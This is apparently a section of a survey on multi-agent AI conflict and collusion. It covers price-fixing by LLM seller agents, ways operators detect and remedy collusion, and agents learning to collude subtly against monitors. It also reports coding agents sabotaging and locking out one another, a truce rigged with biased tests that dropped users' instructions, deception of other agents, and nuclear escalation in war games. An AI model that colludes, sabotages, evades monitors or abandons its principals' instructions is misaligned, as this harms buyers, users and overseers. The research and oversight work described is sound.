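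Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, asked nine models to reason step by step before choosing a price, then compared what they wrote with what they did. In markets with two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained 98% of the possible collusive gain. It said that it wanted to cooperate and priced accordingly, so somebody reading its reasoning could have caught it. GPT-5 obtained 56%. Its reasoning gave the most accurate account of which factors drove its prices, so a check for misleading explanations would have made it look like the most trustworthy of the nine. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, obtained 18% without using any cooperative language. (The researchers identified such language from word lists, so they may have missed some.)

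Incriminating notes can also mislead an operator. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of their notes, more than any other model and far more than GPT agents (0.1%), but they colluded much less than Claude or Gemini agents. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended close to the competitive price, and the agents called even those outcomes tacit collusion.

Suppose that 2% of seller pairs collude, that half of these leave incriminating messages, and that 1% of innocent pairs write something that looks incriminating. Finding such a message raises the probability of collusion from 2% to about 50%, while finding none lowers it only to about 1%. If 10% of innocent pairs write such messages because they talk loosely about collusion, finding one raises the probability only to about 9%.

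Reading messages may also become less useful. Anderson warns that if collusion is profitable and developers train agents against a monitor, the agents may learn to collude more subtly. This is a reason to keep at least some monitoring out of training, and to check prices even when the messages look harmless.

### Measuring who could have done better

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect collusion from agents' actions instead of their words. Its agents are supposed to cooperate, for example in dividing up software tasks or scheduling meetings. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while all the others kept theirs. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders.

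Suppose A and B want to keep the best tasks for themselves, so they falsely tell C and D that other good tasks are already taken.

| Agent | Reward earned | Best available reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (suspected) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B (suspected) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The suspected colluders have an average regret of 1 and the others average 4, so the coalition advantage is 3. The operator would compare this with the advantage on the same task when A and B have no private channel. If that advantage is 0.5, the channel has added 2.5.

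Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The coalition advantage rose for 11 models, which is weak evidence of collusion because chance alone would produce a rise in about half of the 19. A language model also scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the score rose by at least one point for only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 models, and the conversation score rose by at least one point for 15.

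The agents' words were only weakly related to their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". An operator that punished agents for their messages alone would penalise some that had done no harm.

If A and B really do take the good tasks first, the measure misses the harm to C, whose regret is zero because it has nothing better to choose. The measure would also have the wrong sign in a market. When both sellers in the earlier example charge 15, each has a regret of 150, because it could have earned 400 by undercutting the other. The buyers have no regret, since neither seller offers a lower price. The coalition advantage is therefore −150, as if the buyers were exploiting the sellers. This isn't a flaw in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, because they designed the measure for cooperative tasks, but a marketplace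 operator should instead treat high regret among sellers as the warning sign.

The measure also assumes that the auditor already knows which agents to suspect. With 100 sellers, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and some will look suspicious by chance.

### When a stronger agent meets a weaker one

Exploitation is hard to recognise because results can be lopsided without it. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents kept prices high but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because their rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. The rivals didn't need to deceive the Gemini agents to do this. The Gemini agents' principals might have done better with a different model, but they would have no obvious complaint against the other sellers.

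Deception is a clearer sign. Anthropic tested how well agents cope with it by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle work out which one was. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed at about 85%. A dishonest seller would therefore gain most from targeting buyers who use weaker models.

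Nakamura and colleagues also found that colluding agents persuaded others most consistently by presenting a poor choice as a helpful suggestion. Claiming authority or offering to trade favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders ended up competing for the same task. An operator that watches only for threats and pressure may therefore miss the tactic that worked most consistently.

A platform's operator may itself be one of the parties exploiting buyers. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents.

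None of these experiments included people who stood to lose money, so they cannot show whether the losing principals would notice. In most cases they probably would not. A shopper whose agent pays $480 for a washing machine sees the machine and the price, but not the identical one for $430 that the agent passed over. Complaints will therefore undercount exploitation and miss most cases in which the agent was fooled without realising it.

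The operator can do better because it has the other listings, so it can calculate how much each buyer's agent overpaid compared with the best equivalent offer. This is a form of regret that suits a market. If agents built on one model overpay by $50 on average and agents built on another overpay by $10 for similar goods, the first model is probably worse at shopping.

That still doesn't show that a seller took advantage of it. To find out, the operator could send a seller the same request through a strong agent and a weak one. If the seller's agent is honest with both but gets a higher price from the weaker one, this is hard bargaining, which the marketplace's rules may allow. If it invents a deadline or a rival bidder only for the weaker agent, the operator has much better evidence of exploitation.

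### Changing one price and watching the response

The same approach works for collusion. Instead of trying to infer the cause of high prices from past records, the operator can change something and see what the sellers do. Suppose it lowers one seller's price for a few days. The main explanations predict different results:

| Why prices are high | What the rival does | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
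| Both sellers' costs have risen | May match the cut, but both then make little or no profit | Suppliers' invoices |
| The sellers punish price cuts | Cuts its own price, then both return to the old one | Whether prices fall when sellers cannot see each other's past prices |
| The agents have explored too little | Reacts slowly or not at all, so the cut is profitable | Whether prices fall when the agents experiment more |
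| One seller sets prices without reacting | Carries on as before | Whether either seller has high swap regret |

A marketplace can run this test by paying for a temporary discount. In the two-seller example, reducing A's price from 15 to 14 would cost the operator 1 per sale, or at most 100 a day. A five-day test would cost at most 500, while buyers overpay by 300 a day because of the collusion. The rival's agent must be able to see the discounted price, and the discount must be large enough to matter to it.

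Honest competitors also match price cuts, so the operator has to watch what happens after the discount ends. If the sellers then quickly return to 15 together, that is more suspicious than the matching itself, though they may do so because 15 is close to cost. Ignoring the discount doesn't clear the sellers, because Lee's agents often ignored undercuts while charging very high prices.

An operator that owns the agents can test copies of them in a simulation with hypothetical prices, without affecting real customers. Lee and Park suggest this but warn that it takes a lot of computing and may fail if agents recognise the test and change their reasoning. They also suggest auditing market outcomes, for example by checking whether prices stay above the competitive level. Outcomes are harder for an agent to fake, but they may not show which agent is responsible.

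Identifying the responsible agent matters most when the operator wants to impose a penalty. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that raised prices earned less than the models that followed it, so a fine for raising prices and a fine based on profits would fall on different sellers. Steering buyers towards sellers that cut their prices doesn't require identifying the responsible agent, so an operator can reasonably do it once it knows that prices are well above cost, and keep fines and bans for cases where it has incriminating messages or a clear pattern of punishment.

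## Do conflicts among agents settle by themselves?

An operator that has recognised a conflict should probably leave it alone if the agents are about to end it themselves. Researchers have watched conflicts run their course among coding agents with contradictory instructions, simple learning programs in games, and language models playing rival governments. Some ended in apologies and others in simulated nuclear war. The conditions under which the agents met seem to explain much of the difference, and an operator can check many of them before deciding how long to wait.

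### Three agents and one program

Anthropic published the most relevant experiment in August 2026, after seeing something similar in real use. It told three copies of a Claude model to move the same program from Python into different languages, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. All three could control the machine that held the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and gave the agents four hours per run.

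All the models quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine, and disguised their own code to protect it. Some of the sabotage ran automatically, so it continued while the agents did other work.

The researchers distinguished four outcomes:

- Force: one agent ends the conflict by locking the others out.
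- Passivity: all but one of the agents refuse to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agree to a resolution, for example by standing down.
- No settlement within the four hours.

Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. In many of the successful runs, the agents left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to intervene.

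The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. If the program had been serving customers, they could have lost access to it long before the truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful actions more quickly and are not necessarily better at coordinating.

### What the principals get from a truce

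A run counts as a truce if the agents agree to stop fighting, whether or not any user gets what they asked for. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result, and abandoned their users' instructions.

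The agents behaved much better than the ones that locked each other out, but nobody asked the losing principals whether they wanted a contest. Suppose one of them is a firm that chose Go because its engineers don't know Rust. If the Rust version saves $2,000 a year in computing and retraining the engineers costs $50,000, the agents' agreement leaves the firm $48,000 worse off in the first year. An agent can bargain well on its principal's behalf, as advocates of not intervening want, only if it knows what each outcome is worth to its principal and has permission to make concessions.

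A truce can also harm third parties, as it would harm the buyers if the two sellers agreed to end their price war.

If one company gave all three instructions by mistake, the best outcome is for the agents to stop early and ask which language it wants. The truces that ended with the agents asking for a human came closest to this. Even then, the company would have preferred to hear about the contradiction before the sabotage started.

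### Why the experiment gives no rate of conflict

The researchers put a conflict in every run, so the experiment measures how such conflicts end, not how often they arise. An operator needs to know both. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and 98% of such conflicts end in a truce, a rate of one conflict per 100,000 tasks leaves one without a truce every five days, while a rate of one per 1,000 leaves 20 a day.

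The agents in each run were also copies of one model, and all the models came from one company. Copies may reach a truce more easily because they reason alike, or less easily because they all retaliate in the same way. SIPRI pointed out in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with other laboratories' agents.

Some agents avoid conflict by working separately. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Working separately prevents conflict when agents can divide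 up the job, but the three agents translating a single program couldn't divide theirs.

### Scarcity and the ability to fight

Researchers studied conflict among learning programs long before language models could run a computer. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, began from the standard definition of a social dilemma. It uses four payoffs: R if both agents cooperate, P if both act selfishly, T for acting selfishly towards an agent that cooperates, and S for cooperating with an agent that acts selfishly. The game is a social dilemma if

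- R > P
- R > S
- 2R > T + S
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear)

The two sellers in the earlier example meet all four conditions, since R is 250, P is 200, T is 400 and S is zero. Both greed and fear motivate them to cut their prices.

This definition treats cooperation as a single choice. In a *sequential* social dilemma, the agents act over many steps and have to learn how to cooperate or fight. Leibo and colleagues built two such games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back. An agent can fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter.

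The agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. During training, the firing rate mostly stayed the same, and when it changed, it almost always rose. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were generally more aggressive, because the benefit of an attack comes only later. But when apples were plentiful enough, even agents that weighted future rewards heavily did not learn to attack, because one agent could not collect all the apples. Giving more weight to future rewards has a different effect on the two sellers, helping them keep prices high.

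In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt the same prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. Larger neural networks led to more cooperation in Wolfpack but more fighting in Gathering. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of each skill. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. A more capable agent gets better at whichever skill is harder, which may be why the Mythos models were good both at locking out their rivals and at reaching truces.

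The experiments used very small networks in simple games, so the results are best treated as hints about incentives. They suggest that an operator should not expect a dispute over a nearly full job queue to fade while the shortage lasts. An operator has more reason to wait if there is spare capacity, or if no agent can shut another out for long.

### When learning leads to cooperation

Later researchers asked whether agents do better if they take account of how their opponents learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round repeated social dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies, and was not told which kind it faced. The agents learned to cooperate under these conditions.

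Weis and colleagues traced this result through three steps:

1. Facing many different opponents teaches an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. An adaptable agent is easy to exploit. A rival can make cooperation just worthwhile for it and keep most of the gain, which researchers call extortion.
3. When two agents that have both learned extortion meet, each one's pressure pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthens the habit.

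Both the variety of opponents and the uncertainty about them mattered. Agents ended up acting selfishly if they trained only against another learning agent, or if they received information about their opponent's identity or strategy at the start of each game.

When only one agent can influence how the other learns, it may exploit the other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to steer another's learning across several games. In one game, it averaged 2.98 per round and held its opponent to 1.01. In another, it sharply reduced its own cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, then reduced it again. The opponent earned less than it would have if both had acted selfishly. An operator watching only for open conflict would have seen one agent cooperating patiently and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

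These results are more useful for deciding which agents to admit than for deciding how long to wait. The agents learned to cooperate over many training games, and most deployed language models do not retrain during a dispute, so an operator cannot expect two hostile agents to learn the same way within a few hours. Before admitting an agent, the operator could ask whether its developer trained it against varied opponents.

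### Simulated crises

The worst results come from war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the game with eight simulated nations mentioned earlier. In each run, copies of one model governed all the nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The runs began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. None of the five models tested showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the 14 days, from any starting point. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern they could use to predict these jumps.

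Nuclear strikes were rare. In the games that began in peace, they made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5, none by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, and 7% by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All these models are now several generations old.

Instructions can slow this kind of escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful scenario with one small model and asked it to consider ways to de-escalate before each move. This cut the average escalation score by 57%, but the score still rose over the 14 days, reaching 6.5 on the last day compared with 11.1 without the instruction. The instruction gives an operator more time, but no reason to expect the conflict to end.

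More recent models escalated further in a game that put them under more pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games based on seven kinds of crisis. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

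| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

In 329 turns of the game, no model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent reduced its own aggression only 25% of the time. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

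Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far more restraint. It put single questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and either nuclear use or a nuclear threat in 8% to 23%. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies.

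Part of the gap exists because a longer game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using them in each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios and from having an opponent that retaliates. An operator who tests an agent only on single questions may therefore badly underestimate how likely it is to escalate in a long dispute.

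Jensen and colleagues also found that models were inconsistent. When they asked the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The wording of a prompt also affects how much models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the prompt suggested that the United States might use coercion. When English prompts stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell back almost to its original level. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

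Agents probably settle more often than the war games suggest. Payne's game declared a winner even when neither side won outright, so an agent that made peace while behind lost. The coding agents could all stop without any of them losing. An operator should worry more about disputes that resemble the war games, such as two agents competing for a contract that only one can win.

### Messages and shared stakes

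Two experiments changed one condition at a time, which makes it easier to see what helps. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Each version ran 80 times, 20 with each of four models.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
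|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% |

Nearly all the attacks in the first two versions came in the first round. The agents could not read each other's messages until the second round, so the prospect of talking must account for most of the improvement. With three agents or a known end, attacks came somewhat later, but still after fewer than two peaceful rounds on average. An operator who waited to see how such a dispute developed would usually have been too late, and would have done better to open a message channel before the agents met.

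Chupilkin's game ended at the first attack, so it could not show whether agents reconcile after a conflict. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used a game that continued after an attack. Their agents, which ran on a small Google model, played 30 rounds of a social dilemma in which a tenth of all moves flipped at random. An agent could therefore hurt its partner by accident, and the partner could not tell whether the harm was deliberate.

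In one game without messages, an agent acted selfishly in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated at different times until each decided that the other would never cooperate again, and both acted selfishly until the game ended. In a game with messages, one agent announced that it would act selfishly in that round but hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both were cooperating again by round 18. Among agents with no special instructions, messages raised the chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22% after both had acted selfishly. If that chance is the same in every round, the average feud lasts about 11 rounds without messages and between four and five with them.

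Messages can also help agents that lie. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some agents to deceive, and these broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In games between two agents, this eventually hurt the deceiver because its partner stopped cooperating. In another game, four agents shared a supply of apples that some of them had to maintain. With messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, up from 3.76 without them, while the earnings of each benevolent agent fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents could not stop the deceiver from eating the apples without letting the supply run down for everyone.

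Shared stakes therefore help agents settle only in some cases. In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more when the reward for a joint capture was larger, and only wolves near the capture received the reward. In the apple game, an agent could benefit without contributing. An operator can reasonably give two agents time to talk if each can refuse to deal with the other. If they share a resource that nobody can withhold, the operator should check who is doing the work before concluding from friendly messages that the dispute is over.

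Agents can communicate honestly and still fail to cooperate. Anthropic reports that when its agents could talk while playing a repeated social dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and began acting selfishly at the same moment, which sharply reduced their earnings.

### A person to appeal to

Many of the truces among the coding agents included a request for a human to intervene. On Wikipedia, too, the long fight between two bots over references ended after users complained and a developer switched one of them off. It is plausible that agents stop more readily when they can pass the decision to a person, but neither case proves this, because nobody compared similar disputes with and without that option.

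Checking the facts settles a conflict among agents only if they accept the answer. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. The agents had to spot saboteurs among themselves, and they voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault disrupted its work. The next day an administrator confirmed that the fault was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have technical problems.

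The same game shows how easily suspicion can start a dispute. An agent running on DeepSeek wrongly decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code hid a secret message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The coding agents had similarly mistaken conflicting instructions for deliberate obstruction.

An operator can wait longer before intervening if its agents can ask a person to decide and have obeyed such decisions in the past. If they treat the person's reply as one more opinion, the operator has to be ready to enforce its decision by changing the agents' permissions or pausing them.

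### How long an operator can wait

How long an operator should wait depends on how quickly similar disputes settle. Suppose an operator can pay an engineer $200 to end a dispute. Of such disputes, 40% settle by themselves at the end of the first hour, another 40% at the end of the second, and the rest never do. The operator can call the engineer at once, or wait two hours and call only if the dispute is still going on.

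| Cost of the dispute per hour | Does a truce still need the engineer? | Call at once | Wait up to two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | No | $200 | $104 |
| $40 | Yes | $200 | $264 |
| $150 | No | $200 | $280 |

In the first row, the operator pays $40 for the first hour, $40 for the second hour in 60% of cases, and $200 for the engineer in 20%. Waiting is much cheaper. If the agents call a truce by asking a human to decide, the operator pays for the engineer anyway, so waiting only adds the cost of the fighting. That would apply to many of the truces in Anthropic's experiment.

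Waiting beyond two hours is pointless in all three rows because the remaining disputes will never settle. The newer Claude models mostly settled their disputes within about two hours, so that might be a sensible first limit for similar disputes among them. With Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, the operator would have had little reason to wait at all. If the agents can delete data or lock out customers, even the first hour of fighting may cost far more than the engineer.

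An operator should be careful about how it announces a time limit. A known end led to an attack in every one of Chupilkin's games, and agents that expect a person to freeze the dispute at five o'clock may have a similar reason to seize what they can just before. The operator can weaken that incentive by stating in advance that it will reverse any lockout or seizure made during the dispute, whichever agent is ahead when the operator steps in.

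## Does intervention end the problem once it has begun?

An operator that intervenes needs the problem not to come back. Most research on collusion among AI agents studies how it starts, and few experiments have tried remedies on agents that were already colluding. The most thorough of these experiments found that removing the incentive to collude or replacing an offender often fails, while fixing the cause works almost completely. Research on pricing programs and on Reddit's bans shows that simpler remedies can work in other settings.

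### Two agents that stop checking each other's work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed to study how collusion starts. In each episode, two agents separately check a piece of code for bugs, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log, which records every step the partner took. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so the complete log never arrives. An agent that obeys the rule therefore has to reject every time.

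The rewards encourage the agents to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on its partner's work is correct, whether or not it has seen the log. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this game with agents that solved about 87% of their tasks. At that rate, accepting work without seeing the log earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. After most rejections, the agent learns that its verdict was wrong, and it often writes itself a note that relaxes the rule. More capable agents have a stronger incentive to break the rule because their partners are right more often.

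Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted the work. This is a mild form of collusion, since most of that work is sound and under the rule they have no proper way to approve it.

Once both agents had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history and resumed it many times, with a different remedy each time. The experiment used 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs. Every remedy started from the same histories, so differences in how the collusion began are unlikely to explain differences in the results. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

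| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, no notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty and audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
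| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Stopping the reward or adding a penalty

The reward started the collusion, since pairs that never received one did not collude in any of ten episodes. Ending the reward later had much less effect. Even after a notice that rewards had ended, collusion continued in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. GPT-6-Luna's drop was also inconsistent, with collusion falling in only 8 of its 15 histories. Although the protocol forbade accepting, one DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

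The penalty was 10 points each time an agent accepted without the full log. If partners are right 87% of the time, accepting then loses 1.3 points on average, while rejecting still earns 1.3. Any penalty above 7.4 points should have deterred a purely selfish agent, yet the unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any model. The agents saw only a lower score, for just four episodes. An agent that keeps accepting also never finds out what rejecting would have earned.

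Adding an audit message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 19%, and the rate fell in all 15 histories. The other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes. An operator that penalises an agent should therefore tell it why, but should not assume that the explanation will be enough to stop the collusion.

The effect of a notice may also depend on the task. One small trial gave GPT-6-Luna agents a database search task instead of a code-checking task. Collusion continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when the agents were told. Announcing the change takes very little effort, so it is worth trying first.

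### Replacing an agent or wiping its memory

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the new agent always rejected unverified work, so the pair never colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. An operator that counted only joint violations would have thought the problem was solved. The remaining GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted unverified work less often than they had with their old partners, so a partner that followed the rule had some influence on them.

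Collusion soon returned while the reward was still in place. The table shows how many pairs again accepted each other's work in at least two of the first five episodes.

| Model | One colluder kept | Both agents new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion formed again in 69 of 90 runs with mixed models, so choosing a newcomer from a different company did not prevent it. The DeepSeek row also shows that a fresh start helps little when the incentive remains and the model learns quickly.

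Wiping both memories and stopping the reward ended collusion in every history. Wiping only part of the memory was much less reliable. Deleting the agents' past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna and cut it to 45% for Gemini, but DeepSeek agents colluded in at least 99% of episodes no matter which single part Cahyono deleted. Deleting the private notes in which agents reflect on each episode had little effect on any model.

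Memory that expires may be a gentler alternative to a full reset. In a trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories, pairs that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. Pairs that remembered five episodes stopped after three more episodes. But Luo and colleagues warn that restricting memory removes what makes long-running agents useful. An agent with expiring memory may also forget what its principal asked for last week.

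### Repairing the rule

The most effective remedy was making it possible to follow the rule. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. The colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted the faulty work.

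The repair probably worked because it removed the conflict between the rule and the reward. An agent that reads the log can follow the rule and also get its verdict right. In another test, GPT-6-Luna colluders had 60 chances to protect their partners by falsely telling an auditor that the log had arrived, and they never did. They had stopped following one impossible rule without becoming generally dishonest. This also suggests that an operator may sometimes find such collusion by asking the agents.

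This test measured whether agents caught faulty work, so its results are not directly comparable with the collusion rates in the first table. Cahyono also knew the cause in advance because it was part of the game, whereas an operator would have to find it first.

The experiment has other limits. It used one game, mostly with one kind of task, and included only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer might have stopped more easily. The agents also kept a full transcript of earlier episodes, while many deployed agents keep only summaries.

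Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in two simulated markets, but neither gave a usable test because fresh agents did not start out competing. In one, GPT-6-Luna agents ran two rival firms. Replacing one agent took at least one firm's price out of the range defined as collusive in 21 of 30 periods, but the new agents opened with prices above even the monopoly price, so buyers would have been worse off. In the other market, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and kept charging the last price. Most of those sellers had not been colluding, but their behaviour shows that wiping an agent's memory achieves little if the agent can read the same information elsewhere.

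### Pricing programs that collude only with a familiar rival

Replacing one seller works much better against simple learning programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They then switched off learning and matched sellers with others from different pairs. Their collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In the earlier example with two sellers, this would be like the price dropping from about 14 to 12.40.

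The effect wears off if the programs can keep learning. In a similar earlier test, Calvano and colleagues left learning on, and the sellers' share of the possible extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. At one price change a minute, 30,000 periods take about three weeks. A marketplace that brings in a new rival might therefore get a few weeks of lower prices and should check prices again afterwards.

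Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also challenge the view that punishment keeps these prices high. Forcing one seller to raise its price set off the same reaction as forcing it to cut its price, so sellers were not reacting specifically to undercutting. A seller that planned ahead against its rival's fixed strategy could have earned 17.5% more on average. But a single price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, so an operator that pays for one brief discount may not teach a seller that competing is profitable. To learn that, the seller would have to try a longer series of prices.

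*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) also found that collusion broke down when pricing programs met new rivals. But programs that could see only their own past prices learned simpler strategies, and in some markets their collusion survived a change of rival. Firms that agreed to design their programs this way could therefore keep prices high even if the operator kept changing which programs met. An operator that sees collusion survive such changes should check whether the sellers' software shares a design or a supplier.

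Q-learning programs may differ from language models here because they learn what to do in the situations their partner creates, and a new partner creates different ones. Cahyono's agents had learned that a summary is good enough evidence, which they could apply to any partner. But the two kinds of agent were also playing different games, which could also explain the contrast. Nobody yet knows whether language models that have learned to keep prices high would do so with a new partner. The failed market trials were meant to test this.

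Cartels among human firms can also break up when an outsider arrives. Idowu and colleagues describe how the three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012. All three then launched cheaper brands to protect their market share. The new company helped because it competed, so a newcomer that quickly learns to match its rivals' prices would not have the same effect.

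### After Reddit closed its hateful forums

Platforms that moderate people have far more experience of what happens after a ban. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment. They included r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a smaller racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared users of these two forums with similar users elsewhere on the site.

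| | r/fatpeoplehate | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stopped posting | 21% | 19% |
| Similar users who stopped posting | 10% | 16% |
| Change in hateful words among users who stayed | −91% | −81% |

The last row is measured relative to the similar users. Hateful language did not change significantly in the Reddit forums that these people moved to. Reddit also closed copycat forums before they could grow, which probably helped. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) suggests that many r/fatpeoplehate users lost interest in the site because they could not form a new community there.

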